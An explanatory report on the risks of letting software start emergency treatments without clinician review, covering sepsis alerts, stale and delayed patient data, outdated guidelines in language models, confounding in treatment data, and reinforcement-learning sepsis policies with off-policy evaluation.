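# Safety risks of automated treatment recommendations in emergency care without clinician review

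## What automated treatment recommendations are and what clinician review adds

An automated treatment recommendation is software output that names a treatment, a dose or a level of urgency for a particular patient. Hospitals mostly pair it with clinician review, in which a qualified person checks that the recommendation suits the patient before it takes effect. Review is harder in emergency care because some conditions kill within minutes and qualified staff are often busy with other patients. The safety question is what goes wrong when review is skipped, deliberately or for lack of time, and when the time saved justifies the risk.

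Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case from a few years ago, as told by Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years of experience at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Because of the flag, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working adequately, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard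 the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital declined to discuss the case.

The flag may well have been right, since low blood pressure is a common sign of severe sepsis and a patient can have sepsis and failing kidneys at once. The software supplied only a level of urgency, and the hospital's protocol turned that into an order for fluids. An accurate sepsis alert would have led to the same order, so better prediction alone would not have protected her.

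Hart's check added a fact about this patient that the protocol did not account for. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients walk and answer questions. A catheter is a more obvious sign than those, and her kidney disease may also have been in the record. *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) describes the same mismatch, with sepsis protocols in renal failure as its example of a recommendation that omits key context.

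### Four degrees of automation

At the lowest level of automation, the software only raises an alert, as in Nevada. Sepsis alerts are now common. Epic counted 731 hospitals using version 2 of its Epic Sepsis Model, the prediction software in its widely used record system, as of August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

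At the next degree of automation, the software names a treatment and a clinician approves it. For the Nevada patient, the software would have completed a fluid order on the screen for a clinician to accept. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of the Colorado system UCHealth, said in a Becker's Hospital Review article, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), that AI can currently recommend strongly and prebuild orders, but a clinician must accept them. He attributed this limit to regulation, liability and culture, and thought the models could already do more. Some research systems are designed to do more. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that takes a history by chat, orders tests, prescribes drugs and schedules procedures in a simulated hospital record. *Auditable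 Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Decision2Care, which picks a drug and its dose, route and frequency. Both systems worked on records of past patients, and both teams call for prospective studies.

Some automated systems deliver treatment unless somebody stops them. One is the wearable defibrillator, a vest that monitors the heart rhythm of a person at risk of cardiac arrest and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous, treatable rhythm. The delay before the shock is 25 to 60 seconds, according to the Arizona Department of Health Services, and depends partly on whether the patient presses the response buttons. Only a conscious wearer can hold off a mistaken shock, but the person who needs a shock is unconscious. Drug orders in emergency departments are subject to very different regulations and habits, and treatment by default there is still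 only a proposal. None of the executives in the Becker's article described letting software release a treatment order, and Yale New Haven Health requires a human in the loop for every clinical decision tool.

Closed-loop systems are the most automated. The device measures the patient, adjusts treatment and measures again, with no person approving each step. In emergency care, for example, such a device can control a breathless patient's oxygen flow. Existing closed-loop devices do narrow jobs, and software that would run a septic patient's whole treatment this way is still being researched.

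In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) place the point on this scale where a clinician's consent stops being necessary at actions that can proceed without someone authorizing them for that case at that time. They classify a particular task and action within its workflow rather than a product, which is more useful. The Nevada flag was formally advice, but once the protocol and the charge nurse had acted on it, fluids would be given unless the bedside nurse objected, and objecting meant defying an instruction.

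### Review that is missing and review that has no time

A wearable defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone reviewing the decision first. The checks happen beforehand. A physician prescribes the vest, and its settings determine which heart rhythms trigger a shock and how long the device waits. The informatics association AMIA uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for systems that decide and act without human review, and "human-in-the-loop" for those where a person approves the action first.

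A hospital can nominally have clinician review of automated treatment recommendations but come close to having none in practice. In *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025), Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, described having about three minutes with the chart of a patient who arrives by ambulance before decisions must begin. Martin compared closing the existing pop-ups to a sword fight. Kerstin de Wit, who teaches emergency medicine at Queen's University in Canada, said doctors cannot always fully examine patients who are waiting in hallways.

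Decision2Care finishes a diagnostic work-up in a median of 2.2 seconds, answering 233 typed questions on average, and logs the probabilities behind each answer. A physician who spent all of those three minutes on the log would have about three quarters of a second per question. Such a log is useful for finding out afterwards why a decision went wrong. Bao and colleagues used one to trace each of four confident errors to a single imaging report. But it does little for a patient whose order is waiting, unless someone has decided in advance which few entries a reviewer must see.

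Clinician review that exists only on paper is arguably more dangerous than no review. A designer who expects no reviewer has reason to build in narrow limits, whereas one who expects a clinician to catch mistakes can tolerate more of them. If the clinician then has no time to check, the patient is protected by neither narrow limits nor review. Physicians still remain answerable to licensing boards, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Even people with time to check show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it did not flag.

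US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but it has become less clear whether software for time-critical decisions can qualify. In its January 2026 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration removed most of the language that automatically denied such software the exemption. However, National Law Review found at least one passage that still denies it.

### How often an alert is right

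Sepsis software gives each patient a score and warns staff or triggers an action when the score exceeds an alert threshold that the hospital chooses. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are for patients with sepsis, and neither sensitivity nor specificity measures it.

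At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues set the threshold for version 2 of the Epic model to catch 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and measured a specificity of 83%. At those rates, if 41 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model alerts for about 25 of them (0.60 × 41) and for about 163 of the 959 patients without sepsis (0.17 × 959).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
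| Alert | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| No alert | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 25 out of 188, or 13%.

The same software had an AUROC of 0.82 at that hospital. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.82, seven in eight alerts can still be false, because AUROC compares one sick patient with one well patient, while the hospital has 23 well patients for every sick one. The share of false alerts grows as sepsis becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 6 correct alerts and 168 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 3%.

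If every alert started fluids and antibiotics automatically, the software would treat 188 people, 163 of them without sepsis, and would leave 16 people with sepsis untreated. On these numbers, the policy would do more good than harm only if the average benefit to a treated patient with sepsis were more than about six and a half times the average harm to a patient without it. Some of the 163 will have an infection that has not damaged their organs and will need antibiotics anyway, which lowers the average harm. But clinicians would have recognised many of the 25 treated patients with sepsis without the software, so the only benefit to those patients is the time saved.

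Treatment for sepsis can cause harm, and some patients are at greater risk than others. Most adults can clear an extra litre or two of fluid, but in a patient with failing kidneys or a weak heart, the excess can collect in the lungs and make breathing harder. Antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions, some can injure the kidneys, and by killing normal gut bacteria they can allow a dangerous bowel infection to develop. They also encourage resistant bacteria, which can make later patients' infections harder to treat. Low blood pressure may come from bleeding or a heart attack instead of sepsis, and a patient treated for sepsis by mistake may wait longer for the right diagnosis. Average results hide these differences between patients. A reviewer is useful largely for identifying the few patients for whom the standard treatment is a bad idea.

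### The case for acting without review

A fair comparison also has to count deaths from delayed treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour of delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD)* reports that the chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic heart rhythm that the wearable defibrillator treats, falls by 10% with each minute of delay.

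These rates lead to quite different conclusions about review. In ventricular fibrillation, a five-minute check would reduce the patient's chance of survival by 40 to 50%, depending on whether each minute removes a tenth of the original chance or a tenth of what remains. No plausible benefit from review would justify that loss. In sepsis, if the hourly figure scales down evenly, the same five minutes would raise mortality by about a third of one percent. Most of the avoidable delay in sepsis comes before anyone suspects it. Among the cases that the Epic model detected, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first orders, depending on the hospital. Nearly all of that lead would remain after a clinician checked the alert.

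The case for clinician review assumes that a clinician is free. If a patient would have to wait two hours for that review, the argument for starting treatment without it is much stronger. Hospitals do face staff shortages. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses at New York City hospital systems were on strike, with safer staffing among their demands. Their union had drawn the opposite conclusion from the shortage, arguing that hospitals were putting money into AI while units went understaffed.

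Clinician review is also fallible. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of remote patient monitoring, an AI agent identified 97.5% of emergencies, while six clinicians together identified 60.0%, with individuals ranging from 13% to 80%. The clinicians had unlimited time, so haste does not explain the gap. The agent rated 18.9% of cases as too urgent, a lower rate than two of the six clinicians. However, it was sorting patients by urgency rather than recommending treatment, and a needless call to a patient does much less harm than a needless drug.

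MIRA also diagnosed more accurately than physicians, scoring 87.8% against 78.1% for four board-certified doctors on 311 emergency cases. The doctors worked under the same conditions as the agent, questioning a simulated patient by chat and reading recorded findings. This made the comparison fair but removed some of what clinician review adds, because nobody could look at the patient and notice a catheter. I therefore read the result as strong evidence about reasoning from a record, but weak evidence that the bedside check is unnecessary.

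*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which nurses using an AI triage tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The nurses still made the decisions, so these results do not by themselves justify removing clinicians. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (PHTI, 2026) observes that most products on sale are assistive or semi-autonomous, and argues that the full value of clinical AI requires progress towards full autonomy. By contrast, UW–Madison's *UW physician helps shape national guidance on AI in emergency medicine* reports that the American College of Emergency Physicians' task force on AI made keeping physicians involved in clinical decisions a priority.

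The argument for automated treatment without clinician review is strongest where no clinician is available. The Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation's *Lifevest* points out that a wearable defibrillator can protect people who are alone. Much the same reasoning applies after an earthquake, or on a battlefield where one medic has twenty casualties and cannot evacuate them. The alternative there is often no treatment, so a recommendation too unreliable for a staffed hospital might still save lives. But the potential harms also change, because nobody is there to stop a drip when an unattended casualty starts to struggle for breath, as someone could in a hospital. The casualty has only whatever stopping rule the designers built in.

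## Old, late and missing patient data

Treatment software relies on data recorded earlier. If the patient's condition has changed since then, the data are out of date, even if they were accurate when recorded. A clinician at the bedside can reassess the patient before acting. Without that check, the patient gets treatment suited to their condition at the last measurement.

### From the bedside to the model

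A blood pressure cuff measures only when it inflates, and only some of its readings reach the chart. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared bedside monitors with nurses' charts for 25,751 visits at Stanford. Nurses charted vital signs a median of four times per visit, and the median visit lasted 324 minutes, so a new entry came roughly every 80 minutes. Mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, fell below 65 mmHg in 1,417 patients after monitoring began. The chart showed low pressure in 364 of them (26%), a median of 15 minutes after the monitor did. Software that read only the chart would have missed the fall in the others. Some of the uncharted low readings were probably errors from a loose cuff or a moving arm, which nurses were right to leave out.

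Charting also delays patient data. Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018), in *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, followed 200 vital-sign measurements at a Stockholm emergency department. Readings took a mean of 7.7 minutes to reach the record when staff entered them by hand and 0.6 minutes when the device sent them automatically.

Staff often backdate late entries. A nurse who takes a blood pressure at 14:10 but enters it at 14:40 will usually file it under 14:10. The record then shows correctly when the reading was taken, but hides that the software did not have it for half an hour. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes the same problem with drugs, where software cannot compare a dose with the order until the nurse charts it. Software that also prescribes might order a second dose of a drug the patient has just had. Recorded times can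 also be wrong. In *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader*, the time of the first adrenaline dose in the hospital system was off by a median of 3 minutes 43 seconds. Teams usually repeat adrenaline every three to five minutes during a cardiac arrest, so software that timed the next dose from the record could be wrong by a whole dosing interval.

The reading then has to reach the model, which uses it only at its next calculation. A blood-culture model in Amsterdam recalculates every 20 minutes. If a nurse charts a blood pressure eight minutes after measuring it, transfer is instant and the model runs on the Amsterdam schedule, the reading is 8 to 28 minutes old when the model first uses it. If the next measurement is taken 80 minutes after the first and charted with the same delay, the old reading will be 88 to 108 minutes old before the new one replaces it.

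A laboratory result takes longer, because somebody must order the test, draw the blood and analyse it. In the emergency departments covered by *Data quality assessment in emergency medical services*, a doctor's paper order waited a mean of 24 minutes before staff entered it in the computer, and the result appeared 118 minutes after that. For 6% of orders, the computer entry carried an earlier time than the doctor's order, so at least one of the two times was wrong. Electronic ordering removes only the wait for staff to enter the order. A potassium result describes the blood when it was drawn, possibly before the patient received any treatment.

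### Why tests on past records hide the delay

Researchers usually test a model on past records before anyone uses it. They pick a moment, say 14:15, and give the model everything filed under an earlier time. That includes a blood pressure taken at 14:10 that the nurse did not enter until 14:40, so the model gets data in the test that it could not have had at 14:15. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing the information that was visible at the moment of each prediction.

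In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how late results affect models that diagnose patients about to be admitted from the emergency department. Laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after their timestamps, and radiology reports 1.8 hours after. Removing results that nobody could yet have read changed the inputs for 26% of encounters and the answers of the researchers' own trained model for 12%. That model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were right with the share of true diagnoses it found, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. The fall is modest on average, but it probably matters more for conditions diagnosed mainly from imaging, because 19% of radiology reports were removed and only 3% of laboratory results. Imaging was the main evidence for 92% of the stroke and brain-haemorrhage diagnoses.

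Some timing errors barely change a model's measured performance. In *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive care patients, 10% of clinical notes had timestamps earlier than when they were created, yet correcting this lowered the average AUROC of a comparison model by only 0.001. But the model used only the existence and type of each note, not its text, so the early timestamps could leak little information.

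### Infrastructure shift

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the effect of data delivery on a model's performance from the effect of time. They studied a University of Michigan model that predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotics. They defined infrastructure shift as the change in performance caused by differences in how a hospital extracts and processes data for research and for live use. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the team built a faster live feed with delays of up to eight hours. They ran the model on this feed for a year, covering 26,864 hospital encounters, without showing the scores to staff.

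Afterwards they extracted the same year's data from the research database. The two versions covered the same patients, so any difference between them came from the data feed.

| Period and data source | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

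The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.011 between the first row and the last. The live feed lowered it by 0.016, and changes over the year raised it by 0.005. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), worsened by about 0.026. Changes over the year account for 0.023 of that and the live feed for 0.003.

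I would not rely heavily on either split. The loss from the feed was not statistically significant. The Brier scores are also poor for an infection that only 0.7% of patients caught, since predicting a 0.7% risk for everybody would have scored about 0.007. The model's scores were useful for ranking patients but not as probabilities.

This model ran once a day on patients who stayed at least three days, so an eight-hour delay matters much less than it would in an emergency department where the median visit lasts about five hours. Other live tests have had mixed results. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models at Stanford that predict abnormal laboratory results, and all 12 had a lower AUROC live than in retrospective testing. The largest drop, for sodium, was from 0.79 to 0.71. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the data feed from that of changes in patients,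 and it was not specific to emergency care.

The Amsterdam blood-culture model did run in an emergency department. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, found an average AUROC of 0.78 over 3,035 live visits, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of earlier tests. However, they scored only the last prediction of each visit, when most results would have arrived. A recommendation in the first half hour is based on far less data. In *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), performance dropped by 10% on new hospital data. The model relied on trends over six hours, and the paper attributes the drop to nearly 40% of the new data coming from patients with under five hours of records.

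### How error grows with the age of a reading

A simple formula shows how quickly a blood pressure reading loses its value. The typical error from using a reading of age d is

√(2s²(1 − e^(−d/T)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the patient's pressure around its own average, and T is the decorrelation time, which sets how fast readings stop resembling each other. Two readings taken d minutes apart have a correlation of e^(−d/T). The variance of their difference is s² + s² − 2s²e^(−d/T), and its square root is the typical error.

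For example, if s = 15 mmHg, T = 60 minutes and the reading is 30 minutes old, then e^(−0.5) is 0.61 and the error is √(2 × 225 × 0.39), or about 13 mmHg. Kim and Jin found an average standard deviation of about 6 mmHg within a visit, so an s of 15 mmHg describes an unusually unstable patient. The 60-minute value for T is an assumption.

| Age of reading | Typical error, unstable patient (s = 15) | Typical error, average patient (s = 6) |
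|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 mmHg | 2 mmHg |
| 15 minutes | 10 mmHg | 4 mmHg |
| 30 minutes | 13 mmHg | 5 mmHg |
| 60 minutes | 17 mmHg | 7 mmHg |
| 120 minutes | 20 mmHg | 8 mmHg |

Suppose software starts noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg. The unstable patient's last reading, taken half an hour ago, was 60. If 60 is typical for this patient and the fluctuations follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that the pressure is already above 65 and the patient no longer meets the rule for starting the drug. If the last reading was instead a typical 72, there is more than a one in four chance that the pressure is now below 65 and the software is withholding a drug that the rule requires. A clinician would measure the pressure again, which takes about a minute.

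Once the last reading is more than 42 minutes old (T × ln 2), the patient's own average is a better guide to their current pressure. The formula also assumes that pressure varies around a steady level. A bleeding patient's pressure falls, so an old reading will usually be too high, and averaging more old readings will not correct that.

### Outdated lists, outages and broken rules

Medication and allergy lists can be wrong for months. If a stroke patient started a blood thinner at another clinic last week that isn't on the list, a clot-dissolving drug could cause a fatal bleed. An unrecorded allergy can lead to a severe reaction, and an incorrect allergy label can keep software from recommending the best antibiotic. Nobody seems to have measured how often outdated lists lead to wrong automated recommendations in emergencies. Ötles and colleagues offer indirect evidence that medication data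 matter. When they replaced the live 90-day medication histories with the versions from the research database, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study, the largest gain from any group of inputs.

Outages are especially dangerous when nobody notices them. If vital signs stop arriving and the software keeps using the last values, a patient who was stable at 14:00 will still look stable at 16:00. The Michigan feed failed on 10 of 356 days. In 46 hospital stays (0.2%), the live risk score differed from the later reconstruction by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the model had not run. There were too few of these stays to change the average much, but the score was close to useless for those patients. An outage of the whole record system would affect every patient at once. When the system recovers, staff enter the backlog,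 and the software may treat hours-old readings as new.

A decision rule can also fail while patient data are still arriving. Most rules depend on lists of codes, for example all the codes that count as "antibiotic given". *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. With such a list, a sepsis rule could count antibiotic eye drops as the start of sepsis treatment.

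Updates can cause similar failures without warning. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* reports cases from the US Veterans Affairs system in which inactivated radiology codes failed to trigger notifications and a software upgrade lost patients' recall appointments. These were outpatients, so their doctors had weeks to notice. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, developed a method for finding faulty alerts at a large health system. Faulty alerts that still appear are easier to find than those that have stopped appearing, because staff complain about them or dismiss them.

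### Language models and superseded guidelines

A language model learns medical advice from text written over many years, and some of that advice is out of date. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, asked eight models 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusions. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, but random guessing among the three possible answers would have produced it about 33% of the time. A larger set of questions provides better evidence, since average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models tested are also old by now.

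Giving a model the current guideline does not fully solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9%. Incomplete answers are not always harmful, and 91.6% of that model's answers were clinically correct. In a sample of answers from a much smaller model, two clinicians judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong.

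The smaller model kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the revision changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, compared with 3.0% when the revision added something new. In 2021, for example, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign downgraded its advice to give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram from a strong recommendation to a weak one. Software that still used the old rating might treat that volume as mandatory for a patient like the woman in Nevada.

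### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is to send readings to the record automatically. Besides the Stockholm result, *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* reports that on general wards, readings took 4.3 minutes to reach the record with wireless monitoring and 44.7 minutes without it. On the wards without it, staff called the rapid response team a mean of 41.8 minutes after the measurement, slightly before the average reading reached the record, so they were acting on information that software would not yet have had. But automatic transfer also removes a check. One Stockholm respondent pointed out that a cold patient can show a falsely low oxygen level, and wanted somebody to look at the values first.

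An age limit makes software reject inputs that are too old. The table above suggests that if an error of 10 mmHg is acceptable for a drug decision, the limit for the unstable patient is 15 minutes. For the average patient, the error never exceeds 8.5 mmHg, however old the reading, so a single limit would be either too loose for unstable patients or needlessly strict for average ones. There is little direct evidence that age limits improve care. *The impact of recency and adequacy of historical information on sepsis predictions* favours a small amount of recent data over a long history when predicting sepsis far ahead, but found that more history helps when predicting less far ahead.

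A limit also helps only if somebody then takes a new reading. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores* (Wong, Bonnici and colleagues, 2024) studied hospital wards where the protocol required new observations within an hour of an abnormal score. The median wait was 128 minutes with paper charts and 131 minutes with a tablet that displayed the protocol's advice. If the patient is already on a monitor, it would be safer for the software to start the blood pressure cuff itself than to ask for a reading.

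Some systems require a minimum amount of data. The Amsterdam model needs at least 20% of its vital signs and 20% of its laboratory results, and Corbin and colleagues suggest a similar threshold because their models did better with more inputs. But these thresholds don't account for the age of the data, so a patient with a full set of three-hour-old results would meet them.

Visible timestamps let a reviewer see that a pressure reading is 50 minutes old. The nearest evidence comes from *Integration of real-time patient vital signs into an electronic transport checklist*, which tested fresher data rather than labels showing the data's age. Staff noticed abnormal values in 17 seconds with live vital signs in the checklist and 35 seconds without. When nobody reviews the recommendation, the software itself has to act on the timestamp.

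A hospital can store each guideline recommendation with its source, version and date, and withdraw the old version everywhere on the same day. The software around the language model has to keep that information, since the eight models tested in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) correctly named the guideline behind a recommendation at most 30% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues prompted the small model to give priority to the revised evidence, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but the share of revisions it fully applied did not improve significantly. A hospital could also run a set of patient test cases with known correct answers after every guideline change or software update, to catch rules that have stopped working.

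A silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but nobody sees its output, exposes late and missing inputs before they can hurt a patient. Cost is a weak reason to skip it. Cloud computing for the 12 Stanford models cost less than $300 for about five weeks, although the staff who set up such a trial cost far more.

Designers must also decide what the software should do when data stop arriving. If a treatment has not started, the software can withhold its recommendation and call a clinician. Stopping a drug that is already running is less safe. Blood pressure may collapse within minutes if the software shuts off noradrenaline because it has lost the pressure signal, but may rise dangerously high if it keeps increasing the dose in response to an old low reading. For a short gap, holding the current dose and sounding an alarm is probably the least risky choice, provided that somebody is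 near enough to respond. No study has yet compared these options in emergency patients, so designers must rely on engineering judgement and knowledge of the drug.

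## How systems learn which treatment to recommend

A sepsis alert only predicts who is ill or soon will be. To recommend a treatment, software has to estimate how the same patient would do with and without a drug. Two patients can face the same 40% risk of death and need opposite treatments. The woman in Nevada needed her blood pressure raised, but her failing kidneys made the standard fluids dangerous.

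Researchers can't check a treatment choice by waiting for the outcome, as they can with a prediction, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees what would have happened under another. Statisticians call the missing outcome a counterfactual. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* points out that ordinary predictive models do not explicitly represent how a clinician's action changes the patient's later condition. Software that recommends treatment has to estimate the counterfactual from patients who got the other treatment, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how closely those patients resemble the one being treated.

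### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who also die more often. Records can therefore make a good treatment look harmful, which is called confounding by severity. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, half mild and half severe, and clinicians give a drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. Severe cases then make up 80% of the treated patients but only 20% of the untreated ones.

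| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

In both groups, patients who got the drug died less often, even though the bottom row shows a death rate nearly twice as high among those who got it. The right method is to compare treated and untreated patients separately for mild and severe cases, then average over all patients. If all 1,000 patients had taken the drug, 22.5% would have died (the average of 5% and 40%), and if none had, 30% would have. Giving everyone the drug would therefore save 75 lives, but software that used only the totals would withhold it.

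The correction works only if the record shows who was severely ill. Clinicians rely partly on signs, such as mottled skin or a confused answer, that may never be entered in a field the software reads. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether they do. A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the drug. However, a trial can compare only a few strategies, and treating sepsis involves many dose decisions in a row.

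### The AI Clinician, step by step

Reinforcement learning is a method for learning a series of decisions from their eventual results. A program can learn a board game by trying moves and seeing who wins, but medical researchers can't try random doses on patients, so they use records of what clinicians did. The best-known example for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

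The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted steps with similar values into 750 groups, called states. The software treats all patients in the same state as interchangeable.

The actions are doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The team divided each into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses clinicians had used, which gives 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

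The team then counted how often patients in one state moved to each other state after each action, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From those counts the software worked out a value for every action in every state:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here T is the share of patients who moved from state s to state s′ after action a, and R is the reward on arriving there. The last term is the value of the best action available in the new state, and the sum covers all the states that can follow. The discount γ was 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose that after a low vasopressor dose, 70% of patients move to a state worth 80 and 30% to a state worth 20. The dose is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If giving no vasopressor leads to each of these states half the time, that choice is worth about 50, so the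 software recommends the low dose. The set of such choices, one for each state, is called a policy.

Confounding can distort the 70% figure. If clinicians gave the low dose mainly to patients who looked likely to improve, and none of the 48 variables captured the signs they relied on, the software will attribute recoveries to the drug that would have happened anyway. The developers addressed one obvious case by excluding patients whose records showed vasopressors being stopped shortly before death, because doctors stop these drugs when they judge treatment futile.

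The training data were also sparse for many combinations of state and action. The 13,666 patients had about 14 steps each, or some 197,000 steps across 18,750 combinations. That averages about ten steps per combination, but clinicians heavily favour some doses, so many combinations had almost none.

The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In records from 128 other intensive care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have recommended them 30% of the time.

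### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

To find out whether a policy saves lives without trying it on patients, researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one policy from records made under another. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling. The method gives each past patient a weight that depends on how closely their treatment happened to follow the new policy:

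w = product over all steps of π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

estimated value = Σ(w × R) / Σw

π₁ is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient actually got, π₀ is the probability that clinicians would choose it, and R is the patient's discounted reward. The estimate is a weighted average of real outcomes, in which patients treated as the policy advises stand in for everyone else. Nobody knows π₀, so researchers have to estimate it as well, for instance with a classifier that predicts clinicians' choices, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026).

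A policy that always picks one dose gives a weight of zero to any patient whose treatment differed even once. Komorowski's team therefore softened the policy to choose the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 doses. Suppose two patients each have two treatment steps. The first patient got the recommended dose both times, and clinicians chose those doses in 50% and 25% of similar cases. This patient's weight is (0.99 / 0.5) × (0.99 / 0.25), or 7.8. The second patient got the same recommended dose at the first step but a different dose at the second, which clinicians chose in half of similar cases. This patient's weight is about 0.0017. The first patient counts more than 4,700 times as much as the second, so whether that one person lived or died almost entirely determines the estimate.

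Longer stays make this worse. If clinicians chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each of 14 steps, about one patient in 16,000 would match at every step. The Boston test set had 3,417 patients and would probably contain no such person. In practice, runs of matching doses are more common because many patients stay on the same treatment for days. But those patients tend to be stable, which biases the sample towards people who were going to live. The weights can also become extremely large or small. The developers of AI Clinician II, described in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), had to limit each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰.

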